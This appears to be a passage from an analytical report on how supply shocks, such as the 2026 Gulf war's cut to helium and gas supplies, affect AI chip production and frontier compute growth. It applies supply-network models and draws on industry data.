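The line's weekly output drops suddenly when the stock runs out, but its total loss grows steadily with each week of the shock from the eleventh week onward. A forecast based on the average shock is therefore wrong, as it is with the percolation threshold. If the shock is equally likely to last 5 or 35 weeks, the average length of 20 weeks implies a loss of 400 units, but the actual loss would be either zero or 1,000 units, an average of 500.

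Correlated shocks can exhaust a buffer. The same line loses no output from two ten-week supply cuts of 40 per cent if it refills its stock in between, but it loses 400 units if the second cut starts as the first ends. Refilling is slow, because a line that uses 100 units a week and can buy 110 needs 40 weeks to rebuild a stock of 400. When memory makers have sold their output years ahead, a buyer may not be able to rebuild its stock at all.

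There is little public data on how many weeks of parts AI chip designers hold. Epoch AI estimated the inventories of NVIDIA and AMD from their balance sheets, but it had to assume that the raw materials were mainly HBM and that half of the unfinished chips were dies without memory. It made no estimate for Google or Amazon.

### Substitutes

Economists measure how easily firms can replace one input with another by the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, firms use fixed proportions, as in Leontief's model. Acemoglu and colleagues set it at one, which means firms can partly make up for a scarce input by using more of the others. For an input that accounts for 5 per cent of a firm's costs, the standard formulas give these results:

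| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply of the input falls 40% | Output lost if it falls 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 31% |
| 0 | 40% | 90% |

For a cheap input, whether the elasticity of substitution is 1 or 0.5 makes little difference in a moderate shortage but a large difference in a severe one. If the elasticity is zero, even a moderate shortage causes large losses.

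The 2011 earthquake in Japan offers some of the best evidence on how firms adapt. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) uses a credit agency's records of suppliers and customers for about half of Japan's firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of national output, so the researchers could compare firms outside the area by how closely they were linked through trade to firms inside it. Over the next year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area than at firms further away in the supply network. It was 3.1 points lower at firms with a customer there, and 2.8 points lower at the customers of disaster-area firms' customers.

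Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without trade between firms inside and outside the area. Their estimates also imply that firms could replace one bought-in input with another to a modest degree over a year.

A firm's ability to replace a supplier also depends on which other firms could do the job. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) tested this on a map of about 77,000 firms and 197,000 supply links in the car industry. In each simulated week, a firm that has lost a supplier asks three others to replace it, and they accept only if they have spare capacity, which averages a quarter of their normal deliveries. If the search fails, the firm usually shuts down and its customers start searching too.

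Rolf and colleagues compared two rules for which firms can replace a failed supplier. The loose rule accepts any firm that shares a product with the failed supplier, while the strict rule requires the firm to sell something similar to the lost part. For example, Bosch's Korean subsidiary lists 101 products but supplies Beijing Hyundai with only two, both engine electronics. The loose rule would let a maker of door modules replace it. A typical lost product has about 31,000 possible suppliers under the loose rule and 830 under the strict one.

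When a well-connected supplier failed, three or four other firms shut down on average under the loose rule, and 16 or 17 under the strict one. Because a few products are hard to replace, the choice of rule changed how far failures spread, though it barely changed how often they spread. Under the strict rule, 7 per cent of lost products had ten or fewer possible suppliers, compared with 0.03 per cent under the loose one. In a second experiment, customers failed about 30 per cent of the time when they lost products from the hardest-to-replace quarter, and 4 per cent of the time when they lost products from the easiest-to-replace quarter.

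The strict rule made these cascades 1.2 to 18 times larger, depending on the settings. The range is wide because the database records the product for only 6 per cent of links, so Rolf and colleagues drew the rest at random from each supplier's catalogue. When they tested this method on links with known products, it made parts look easier to replace than they were. The true factor is therefore more likely to be above five than below it, although the known links are mostly deliveries to carmakers and may not be typical.

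The simulation is less useful for timing, because it treats a firm as failed as soon as it runs out of suppliers to ask, even if it has weeks of parts left. About nine in ten failing firms failed in their first week of searching, but for this reason that is weak evidence that stocks hardly matter. Firms that shut down in the simulation also never reopen.

Rolf and colleagues also describe earlier work on the 2011 earthquake that shows how much this assumption matters. One study found almost no substitution between imported and domestic inputs at the American affiliates of Japanese companies. It covers a shorter period than Carvalho's study and concerns parts that often came from the parent company, so the two findings are compatible. Another study, by Inoue and Todo, simulated nearly a million Japanese firms that could not find new suppliers, and estimated indirect losses at more than 100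 times the direct ones. Carvalho's estimate of the total loss is only a little over twice what it would have been without the trade links. The two ratios measure different things, but the wide gap between them suggests that many real firms found replacements.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, calculated the systemic-risk index for six countries, with and without substitution. They had no records of trades, so they built plausible networks from public data on firm sizes and purchases between industries. In Japan, each of the riskiest 0.1 per cent of firms put an average of 0.16 per cent of output at risk if customers could partly substitute, and 48 per cent if they could not. The American figures were 0.09 and 1.3 per cent.

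They also found that incomplete maps exaggerate losses. Deleting every supplier that received less than 1 per cent of a buyer's spending made the riskiest American firms look 1.8 times as dangerous, because small suppliers are also fallbacks. This applies to AI servers, which many firms can assemble, but not to HBM, which only three major firms make. Their version without substitution counts only suppliers that receive at least 5 per cent of a buyer's spending, so for chips it would miss cheap essentials such as helium and capacitors.

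### Bidding

Diem and colleagues assume *proportional rationing*, in which a supplier that loses 40 per cent of its output sends every customer 40 per cent less. In a real shortage, the buyers who pay most or hold the firmest contracts get more. Suppose AI chip designers normally buy a share a of some component and can outbid everyone else. If total supply falls by L, then

loss to AI designers = (L − (1 − a)) ÷ a, or zero if that is negative

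| Fall in total supply | AI buys 12% | AI buys 50% | AI buys all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 17% | 80% | 90% |

The 12 per cent column matches advanced logic in 2025, so AI designers could have outbid phone makers for wafers until 88 per cent of the supply was lost. HBM is close to the last column. AI designers have almost nobody else to outbid for it, so even a small loss of supply means fewer AI chips. Under proportional rationing, AI designers would face the losses in the last column at every stage.

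AI designers could afford to win such an auction because, as Akimitsu argues, the price of one input barely changes the cost of the finished product. Suppose a logic wafer costs $20,000 and yields 40 good dies, enough for 20 AI chips. Doubling the wafer's price would add $1,000 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If the same wafer yielded 400 phone processors, doubling its price would add $50 to the cost of each phone, which could wipe out the profit on a cheap handset. The fall in phone and computer sales during the 2026 memory shortage fits this argument.

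The table still shows the best case for AI designers. Apple could absorb an extra $50 on an expensive phone, and long-term contracts reserve some capacity regardless of what others offer. Governments can also intervene, as several did in early 2021 when they pressed Taiwan to prioritise chips for cars. A winning bid also takes about four months to yield finished chips, because NVIDIA can't use a half-finished wafer of phone processors and AI designers can win only new wafers.

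The move to 3 nm chips weakens this protection. Epoch AI's 12 per cent covers all production from 3 to 5 nm, but a chip designed for one generation can't switch to another without months of redesign, so the protection depends on AI's share of output within each generation. NVIDIA's main chips in 2025 used 4 nm lines, while Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm, where TSMC's lines are already full. If AI chips came to use half of 3 nm output, the middle column would apply, and a 60 per cent fall in that output would reduce their wafer supply by a fifth. The half is illustrative because Epoch AI did not publish a separate share for 3 nm.

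When a shock hits several stages, the stage with the biggest loss after buyers bid for the remaining supply limits AI chip output. If an event had removed 40 per cent of both logic and HBM in 2025, restoring the logic plants first would not have increased AI chip output, because HBM would still have limited it.

The same production line can show what each response adds. Suppose that from the fifth week of the shortage the firm finds a new supplier that provides 10 units a week, and that it can also win 15 units a week from other buyers:

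| What the model includes | Weeks at full output | Output lost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input only | 0 | 40% |
| Also a stock of 400 units | 10 | 20% |
| Also a new supplier | 12 | 12% |
| Also bidding against other buyers | 20 | 0 |

The new supplier adds to the total supply of memory. Bidding only shifts the shortage to another company, which loses the 240 units that the firm wins over 16 weeks. If that company makes phones, the world ends up with more AI chips than it would have had without the bidding, but if it is a rival AI designer, the total number of AI chips doesn't change.

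### Sudden collapse or gradual loss

Production networks can also collapse suddenly. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model firms that each need m custom-made inputs and have n possible suppliers for each one. A supply link works with probability x. If r is the chance that a supplier is itself working, the chance that a firm can produce is

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

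The inner bracket is the chance that a given supplier fails to deliver. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n suppliers of one input fail, and the outer power gives the chance that every input arrives. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, 79 per cent of firms can produce when 84.4 per cent of links work, but none can if slightly fewer links work.

The total collapse happens only in very long supply chains. With six tiers, the same formula gives 97 per cent of firms working when 90 per cent of links work, 69 per cent when 80 per cent do, and 6 per cent when 70 per cent do. That decline is steep but continuous. If each firm needs only one custom input, output declines smoothly even in a long chain.

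Elliott and colleagues' main finding is that firms' own choices can bring a supply network to the edge of collapse. Each firm decides how much to spend on making its supply links reliable. When most of its rivals are operating, competition reduces its profits, and further spending is no longer worthwhile. Under a range of conditions, firms' spending settles exactly at the threshold of collapse. A planner who counted everyone's losses would never stop there, because slightly more spending would greatly increase output.

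The model assumes that firms are too small and numerous for any one of them to matter, which is the opposite of TSMC's position. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to AI chips, but the incentive might. A memory maker that kept a spare plant would pay the whole cost, while much of the benefit would go to its customers.

The car industry simulation shows no such cliff. Ten random failures led to a median of 43 further shutdowns and 100 failures led to 189, so the damage grew more slowly than the shock. Diem's Hungarian core comes closer to a sudden collapse, because its members depend on each other in a loop. The important differences between the models are in what they assume about individual firms, and each could be checked for AI chips:

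| Question | Answer that favours sudden collapse | Answer that favours gradual loss | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when an input runs short? | The plant stops | Output falls in proportion | Weekly output during past shortages |
| How many inputs are essential? | Several, each with its own risk | One | Surveys of plant engineers |
| Do suppliers depend on their customers? | Yes, in loops | No | Supplier lists beyond the first tier |
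| Can a new supplier step in? | No | Yes, within weeks | Approval times and spare capacity |
| Are there stocks? | None | Weeks or months of use | Units held, by component |

Some of these data exist. Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, assembled 27,926 links between suppliers and customers around the semiconductor industry, with company accounts for 60 quarters. Their model used these links to predict changes in revenue, inventory and profit more accurately than rival methods. But the links show only that one company supplies another, not which part it supplies or who else could make it. Quarterly accounts are also too coarse to test for stocks, since a ten-week buffer can run out within a quarter. Hur and Samtani add that most companies know their risks only as far as their direct suppliers, so surveying chip designers alone wouldn't fill these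 gaps.

Researchers have much better supply-chain data for pork than for AI chips. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (Schueller, Diem and colleagues, 2022) traces Austrian pork from farms to supermarkets through 22,938 premises, with the volume on each link, and identifies about 30 premises whose failure would leave many people short of pork. A similar study of AI chips would need delivery volumes for each component, which the companies treat as trade secrets.

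Without such data, a forecaster can still test the models against what happens after a real disruption. If stocks and bidding work as described here, AI chip shipments should hold up for weeks after a loss of logic wafers, while phone makers run short first. After a loss of HBM, AI chip shipments should fall by about the same percentage as HBM supply once stocks run out. In a percolation-style collapse, by contrast, losses would spread to firms that had no shortage of their own and keep growing after the original supply had stopped falling.

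## Checking the models against the 2026 Gulf crisis

The war that broke out in the Gulf in February 2026 was a test of that kind. It cut off natural gas, helium and shipping at the same time, and chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea relied on the Gulf for much of their gas and helium. Taiwan's chip output should have collapsed by the summer if plants stop when they lose an essential input, but it should hardly have fallen if stocks, new suppliers and bidding work as economists assume.

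### From the first strikes to a partial recovery

On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships to stay out of the Strait of Hormuz, tanker traffic fell almost to zero, and on 4 March Iran declared the strait closed. Iranian drones also struck Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies its gas and separates out the helium. Qatar stopped production there in early March, according to the technology site The Stack. The damage to the plants could disrupt supply for longer than the closure of the strait, because a damaged gas plant can take years to repair, while ships can return within days of a truce.

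A ceasefire began on 8 April, but few ships returned, and on 13 April the US Navy started its own blockade of Iranian ports. That month Russia, another large helium producer, restricted exports to protect its domestic supply, as St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

On 16 June, a source told Reuters that the undamaged Qatari plants could reach full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). The American and Iranian presidents signed an agreement to end the war on 17 June. Iran declared the strait shut again on 20 June in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon, but four Qatari tankers entered it two days later, as MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026) describes. The truce collapsed on 8 July,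 and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July.

Shipping recovered slowly from late summer without a peace deal. In October, 31 tankers left the strait carrying liquefied natural gas (LNG), the most since the war began, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz LNG Traffic Hits Highest in October since Iran War Began* (2026). Qatar loaded 23 of them. Its normal exports of nearly 80 million tonnes a year would fill about 80 tankers a month, so its October shipments were less than a third of normal.

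Oil did better. October crude exports were at 82 per cent of their pre-war level, according to Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026), although total ship traffic through the strait was still about 65 per cent below normal in mid-November and attacks on tankers continued. The shipping-data company Kpler no longer expected a full reopening within six months (*Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal*, 2026).

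On 5 December Qatar's energy minister announced that the damaged LNG units would restart by mid-2029, which is ahead of schedule (Cabral 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). Forecasters who assume that a Hormuz closure lasts weeks or months should therefore add a case in which strikes on the plants keep part of the LNG supply off the market for more than three years.

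### How exposed the chipmakers were

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's LNG passed through the strait, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium. Taiwan depended on Qatar far more than the world as a whole did. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Trade statistics usually group helium with neon and other gases, so Qatar's share of helium alone may differ.

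The news site Firstpost reported a much lower figure, saying Taiwan buys about 30 per cent of its helium from Qatar and another 30 per cent from the United States. Hsiao's figure of 88 per cent deserves more weight because it comes with a year and a trade category, and Firstpost's has neither. It also sets a harder test, because a country that loses the supplier of 88 per cent of its helium has to replace nearly all of it.

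The deadline for gas was earlier than the one for helium. Taiwan stores about eleven days' supply of gas and bought close to 30 per cent of its gas from Qatar. If it had replaced none of the Qatari gas and used as much as before, its stocks would have lasted about 11 ÷ 0.3 = 37 days. Tankers already at sea when the strait closed would have added around two weeks, so the stocks would have run out in mid-April.

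### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published on 10 April, rated the risk to Asian chip plants as low even if Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. It started with the cost of energy. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8 per cent of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price,

25 billion kWh × NT$3.81 = NT$95 billion, or about $3 billion

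Epoch AI described TSMC's electricity bill as under 3 per cent of its revenue. TSMC's revenue that year was about NT$2.9 trillion, which makes the share 3.3 per cent, but that is still small. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 per cent. If TSMC's power price had risen as much, the extra cost would have been 2.3 per cent of revenue, and TSMC keeps about half its revenue as operating profit. Electricity would have to cost about 16 times as much to wipe out that profit.

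This argument about price holds only while there is electricity to buy. In a severe shortage Taiwan's government would probably ration power, and a chip plant's supply would then depend more on its priority than on its profits. Epoch AI expected fabs to have priority over other industrial users. It added that the American government would have strong reasons to find gas for Taiwan, and that Taiwan had already announced that an unnamed "major" producer had promised supplies. The forecast rested more on these judgements about governments than on the 3 per cent figure.

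Epoch AI cited an estimate that chipmaking uses 24 per cent of the world's helium supply, and experts who thought chipmakers would outbid other users. The Epoch AI author warned that the subject was outside their expertise. The consultancy Oxford Economics reached the same conclusion as the experts and also pointed to reserves and recycling.

Others expected stoppages. In late March the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that "there is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore", quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. The closure had stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, and suppliers would need months to reposition and refill them and deliver the gas. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so a stranded container loses part of its cargo.

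The Stack reported that some chipmakers were deciding which lines to halt and might run low by the end of April. South Korea expected its reserves to last through June. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that helium could choke the supply of AI chips (Zafar 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

The main disagreement was over whether plants would stop when their helium stocks ran out. The optimists assumed that chipmakers would find other helium before then. The best reply came from Tom's Hardware, which argued that being first in the queue doesn't help if there isn't enough gas. Whether there was enough can be calculated by comparing the remaining supply with demand.

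### How a third less helium affects each buyer

Call the world's pre-war helium supply 100 units. Chipmakers used 24, and hospitals, laboratories, makers of optical fibre and everyone else used 76. Losing 33 units leaves 67. If chipmakers keep their 24, the other users get 43 units, so they lose

33 ÷ 76 = 43 per cent

If suppliers instead cut every buyer's supply by a third, chipmakers receive 16 units and need to win only 8 more from other users, whose losses then rise from 33 to 43 per cent. In theory there was plenty of helium for chips, provided suppliers could move it to Asia.

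Replacing helium with another gas was not realistic. A physicist interviewed in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) estimated that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. The simplest production model is therefore right that a line that needs helium can't run on something else, but it leaves out how much helium a plant can recover, store or buy elsewhere.

Recycling greatly reduces the problem. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. It buys 10 to 20 of every 100 units it uses, so a one-third cut in purchases would leave it 3 to 7 units short. TSMC might cover a gap that small by adjusting its processes, without bidding for more helium.

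Stocks delay the problem. Firstpost cited suppliers who believed that Samsung and SK hynix held four to six months' worth. If Taiwanese buyers held as much, their stocks would have run out on these dates, counting from the start of the war:

| Assumption | Purchases lost | Four months' stock runs out | Six months' stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese buyers can't replace Qatari helium | 88% | Mid-July 2026 | Late September 2026 |
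| Suppliers cut every buyer equally | 33% | End of February 2027 | End of August 2027 |
| Chipmakers outbid other users | 0 | Never | Never |

Plants were still running normally in November 2026, which rules out the first row unless their owners held more than about seven months of helium. This doesn't distinguish between the other two rows, because equal sharing would not have stopped a plant until 2027. Evidence that chipmakers outbid other buyers has to come from what they paid and where their helium came from.

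### What happened to chip output

No widespread stoppages were reported. In June TSMC did not expect a significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on production, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Wang (2026) found in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that plants in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad helium-related disruption at the end of July. In November a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutdowns.

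Companies have good reason to reassure their customers, so their financial results are better evidence than their assurances. TSMC reported record net profit for the third quarter of 2026, and SK hynix reported record operating profit. But these profits are a poor measure of volume, because memory prices had risen several times over. The volume of DRAM shipped that quarter is a more useful measure, and it rose 4 per cent from a year earlier.

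If memory makers had lost a third of their helium and output had fallen in proportion, shipments would have dropped sharply. A loss of two or three per cent could still go undetected in total shipments, because memory plants were already running near full capacity and nobody can observe how much they would have made without the war.

NVIDIA's record sales are weaker evidence than they look, because logic dies leave the fab about 16 weeks before the chip ships. Its latest results cover the quarter that ended in late October, so the last chips in that quarter contained dies finished in early July. Those sales show that TSMC's lines ran well for the first four months of the war. Any trouble that began after the truce collapsed and China banned exports would not have affected NVIDIA's revenue until November.

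The prices and trade figures fit the bidding model. Firstpost reported that the spot price of helium rose by as much as 40 per cent in a single week. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30 per cent on average from July (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). TrendForce, citing the Korean press, reported that Samsung and SK hynix accepted higher prices for long-term supplies from Linde and Air Products, whose helium comes mainly from the United States.

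By mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else, according to customs data analysed in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang 2026). Buyers had found a new supplier within about four months. Higher prices did not deter them, because chipmakers have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices", a Moody's analyst told Morningstar. TechInsights also found that the price rises had little effect on chipmakers' costs.

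Some chipmakers could not buy replacement helium as easily. Polar Semiconductor, a small manufacturer in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, and Marketplace reported that one of them had restricted Polar's allocation. This suggests that forecasters should treat chipmakers as separate bidders for helium. AI chips and high-bandwidth memory earn far more per unit of helium than ordinary chips do, so a deeper shortage would probably affect carmakers' suppliers before it affected NVIDIA.

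S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* similarly predicted that a gradual shift of scarce manufacturing capacity towards the most profitable chips was more likely than a sudden shutdown. Capacity did shift that way in 2026, but the memory shortage is enough to explain the shift without any effect from helium.

The best confirmation of the bidding model would be data showing that helium deliveries to hospitals, laboratories and other users fell by about 40 per cent. Without such data, the evidence for the model is good but indirect.

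### Export bans in response to the shortage

Neither the percolation models nor the production models include governments stockpiling helium or restricting its export, and both happened in 2026. China was already moving to build a helium reserve in June, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). It banned helium exports two weeks later, which Hsiao (2026) argued in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* suggested that Beijing did not expect supply to recover quickly. Russia had restricted helium exports in April, a little over three months before China's ban.

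China imports most of its helium, so its export ban probably removed little from the world market. Russia's controls could have mattered more. Both illustrate that a country is much more likely to restrict exports of a material after another supplier has failed.

The U.S. Department of Energy responded in October by adding helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers, according to St. John. The government no longer has the stockpile that would have helped most, because it finished selling its federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024.

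### Data centres and investment in the Gulf

The war affected AI more directly in the Gulf itself. By early April Iran had struck data centres belonging to Oracle and to Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon's customers had suffered disruptions. Neither company used those sites for AI. The Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI that is meant to start at more than one gigawatt and eventually reach five.

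Epoch AI considered the risk to Gulf data centres medium to high, but doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres. The Gulf states produce only about 2 per cent of world GDP, and electricity costs more in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Fear of another war could drive projects away even if no missile hits them. Developers could then build elsewhere, with some delay, if they found sites with enough power.

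Higher energy prices were a smaller threat to existing data centres outside the Gulf. Epoch AI cited an estimate that electricity for one H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while the chip rents for more than $15,000. A 70 per cent rise in electricity prices would add $700, less than 5 per cent of the rent. Planned sites in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, since a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could lead to some being cancelled.

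The terminals that export American gas were already full before the war, which largely protected American data centres. Foreign buyers could not bid more American gas away, so domestic gas prices stayed stable. The full terminals also limited how much American gas could replace Qatar's in Asia.

Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf money might matter more than the loss of Gulf sites. The region's sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, and its planned AI investments reportedly total as much as $300 billion. The Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars in AI each year, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf provided $50 billion of a $1 trillion annual total and half of it stopped, total spending would fall by 2.5 per cent.

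The loss would fall more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic than on Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which pay for most of their data centres from their own cash flow or by issuing bonds. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside investors, and both were reportedly planning to sell shares to the public. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and explained why the company would seek some of it despite his moral reservations.

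In March Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they did not plan to change their investment strategies, and the later recovery of oil exports makes that more believable. Schuler reported Gulf oil exports in October at 26 per cent below their pre-war level, and prices 35 per cent higher would make up for the lost revenue. North Sea crude stood at about $93 a barrel in mid-November, close to that increase if it cost around $70 before the war. Qatar has less reason for confidence because most of its gas exports had not recovered.

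### How much one survived shock proves

On chip output, Epoch AI's forecast was right for at least the first eight months, and the warnings of stoppages in April or June were wrong. The models that did worst assume that buyers can't replace a lost supplier. One is the version of the percolation model in which every node depends completely on one partner in the other network. A version in which only a few nodes have no alternative would also have predicted that the network would survive, so the crisis is evidence against the assumption of total dependence more than against the mathematics.

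The outcome is much weaker evidence about a larger shock. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two views. On the first, chip production can withstand almost any loss of materials. On the second, it holds up only until about half of an input disappears. The first view predicts survival of a one-third loss with certainty, and the second might give it 90 per cent. After watching the plants survive, the forecaster should lower the odds of the second view from 50 per cent to

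0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.50) = 47 per cent

The estimate based on the earlier count of supply shocks changes just as little. Adding the Gulf crisis as a ninth shock that halted no AI chip line lowers the estimated chance of a halt per shock from 6.3 to 5.6 per cent.

Chipmakers could also compete for helium unusually easily, since other users bought three-quarters of it. By taking helium from those users, they could keep their full normal supply until the world lost 76 per cent of its helium. TechInsights put the United States and Canada at 46 per cent of world production in 2025 and Qatar at 33 per cent. If all three countries stopped producing at once, 21 per cent of world supply would remain, and chipmakers would lose an eighth of their helium even if they took everything that remained. If other users kept just a tenth of their normal supply, chipmakers would lose 44 per cent of theirs.

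That combination is unlikely, but the crisis has increased Asian chipmakers' dependence on the United States. They have replaced one dominant supplier with another, which Wang describes as a new concentration risk. If the United States was also the country that promised gas to Taiwan, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico or an American export restriction could now disrupt both supplies at once.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have no comparable pool of other users, so a war that removed a third of the supply of either would cut AI chip output by about a third.

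A blockade of Taiwan would differ in a more basic way from the 2026 crisis, when chipmakers could buy American helium because ships could still deliver it to Taiwan. A blockade would stop replacement cargoes as well as the original ones, whatever chipmakers offered to pay, and Taiwan's plants would depend on supplies already on the island.

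## Forecasting how much frontier compute a shock would remove

A blockade would eventually stop Taiwan's plants, but the AI chips already in data centres would keep running. Most of them are far from the island. Of all the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. What developers would lose is the growth they had been counting on, and the calculation has four steps:

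1. Estimate the installed stock and its growth rate.
2. Subtract the deliveries that the shock stops, starting after the manufacturing lag.
3. Choose a recovery path: how much factory capacity survives, and how fast it grows again.
4. Decide who gets the chips that remain. Frontier compute, the part that leading developers use for training and experiments, can fall by more or less than the total.

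### The stock and its growth

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that could perform as many basic operations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to enter service after sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

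The stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, and growth now looks a little slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in the latest year and found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

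These figures imply about 52 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 (20 million × 2.6). Annual sales give a similar total. Buyers added about 13 million in 2025, so if sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they added about 33 million that year, raising the total from 20 million to 53 million.

Five leading developers had an estimated 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use in December 2025, or 38 per cent of the running stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The individual figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. If the others did the same, frontier compute was around 3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth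 of the world's running total.

### Half a year without deliveries

Suppose the stock starts at 100 and triples every year, and deliveries stop completely for the first six months. If the factories stop expanding too, they restart at the output they had before and growth resumes where it left off. The stock after a year is then

100 × 3^0.5 = 173, instead of 300

Every later level also arrives six months late, however long the forecast runs.

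If the factories keep expanding during the halt, developers lose only the chips they would have received in those six months, or 173 − 100 = 73. After a year the stock is 300 − 73 = 227. Without the shock, the stock would have reached that level after about nine months, so it is about three months behind. A year later the stock is 900 − 73 = 827, which is less than one month behind.

The lost chips are a fixed quantity, and a growing stock soon makes them look small. Lost capacity reduces every later delivery as well. If a shock permanently destroys a share c of capacity and the rest keeps growing by a factor of g a year, the delay settles at

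ln(1 / (1 − c)) ÷ ln(g) years

If frontier compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, losing a tenth of capacity sets it back 1.3 months, losing half sets it back about nine months, and losing nine-tenths sets it back 2.4 years. These delays last until someone rebuilds the capacity.

The six-month delay is slightly too pessimistic, because chip designers can keep working while factories are idle. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. If that continued through the halt, each chip made afterwards would provide about 14 per cent more computing power per dollar than the ones it replaced, and the lasting delay would shrink to about four and a half months.

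A halt in construction also reduces chip supply later than a halt in production does. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying in January 2026 that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He expected the main effect in 2028 and 2029. A halt in construction in 2027 might therefore reduce chip deliveries most around 2029 or 2030, by which time a forecaster who considered only current output would have expected the shock to be over.

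Epoch AI now estimates that a chip is sold about 10 weeks after its logic wafer is finished, down from an earlier estimate of 16 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14. Installation then takes a few weeks to three months, so a fab stoppage affects the stock of running chips three to five months later.

Finished chips in warehouses can lengthen that gap. In January 2026 NVIDIA held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at cost. If three-quarters of that was AI chips, it equalled six or seven weeks of the four largest designers' 2025 spending on components. Some of these chips were probably among the 700,000 H200s that NVIDIA reportedly meant to sell to China, so this buffer may not last.

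### Capacity outside Taiwan

Recovery from a shock depends on what fabs elsewhere can make. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC's first Arizona fab was still ramping up in mid-2026, after five years of construction. TSMC planned to start moving tools into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. It began building the fifth on 4 December 2026 and has given no public production date for it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

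TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to the United States, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). Much of the output already has buyers. CNAS reported in May 2026 that customers had booked all of the fourth fab's capacity before construction began.

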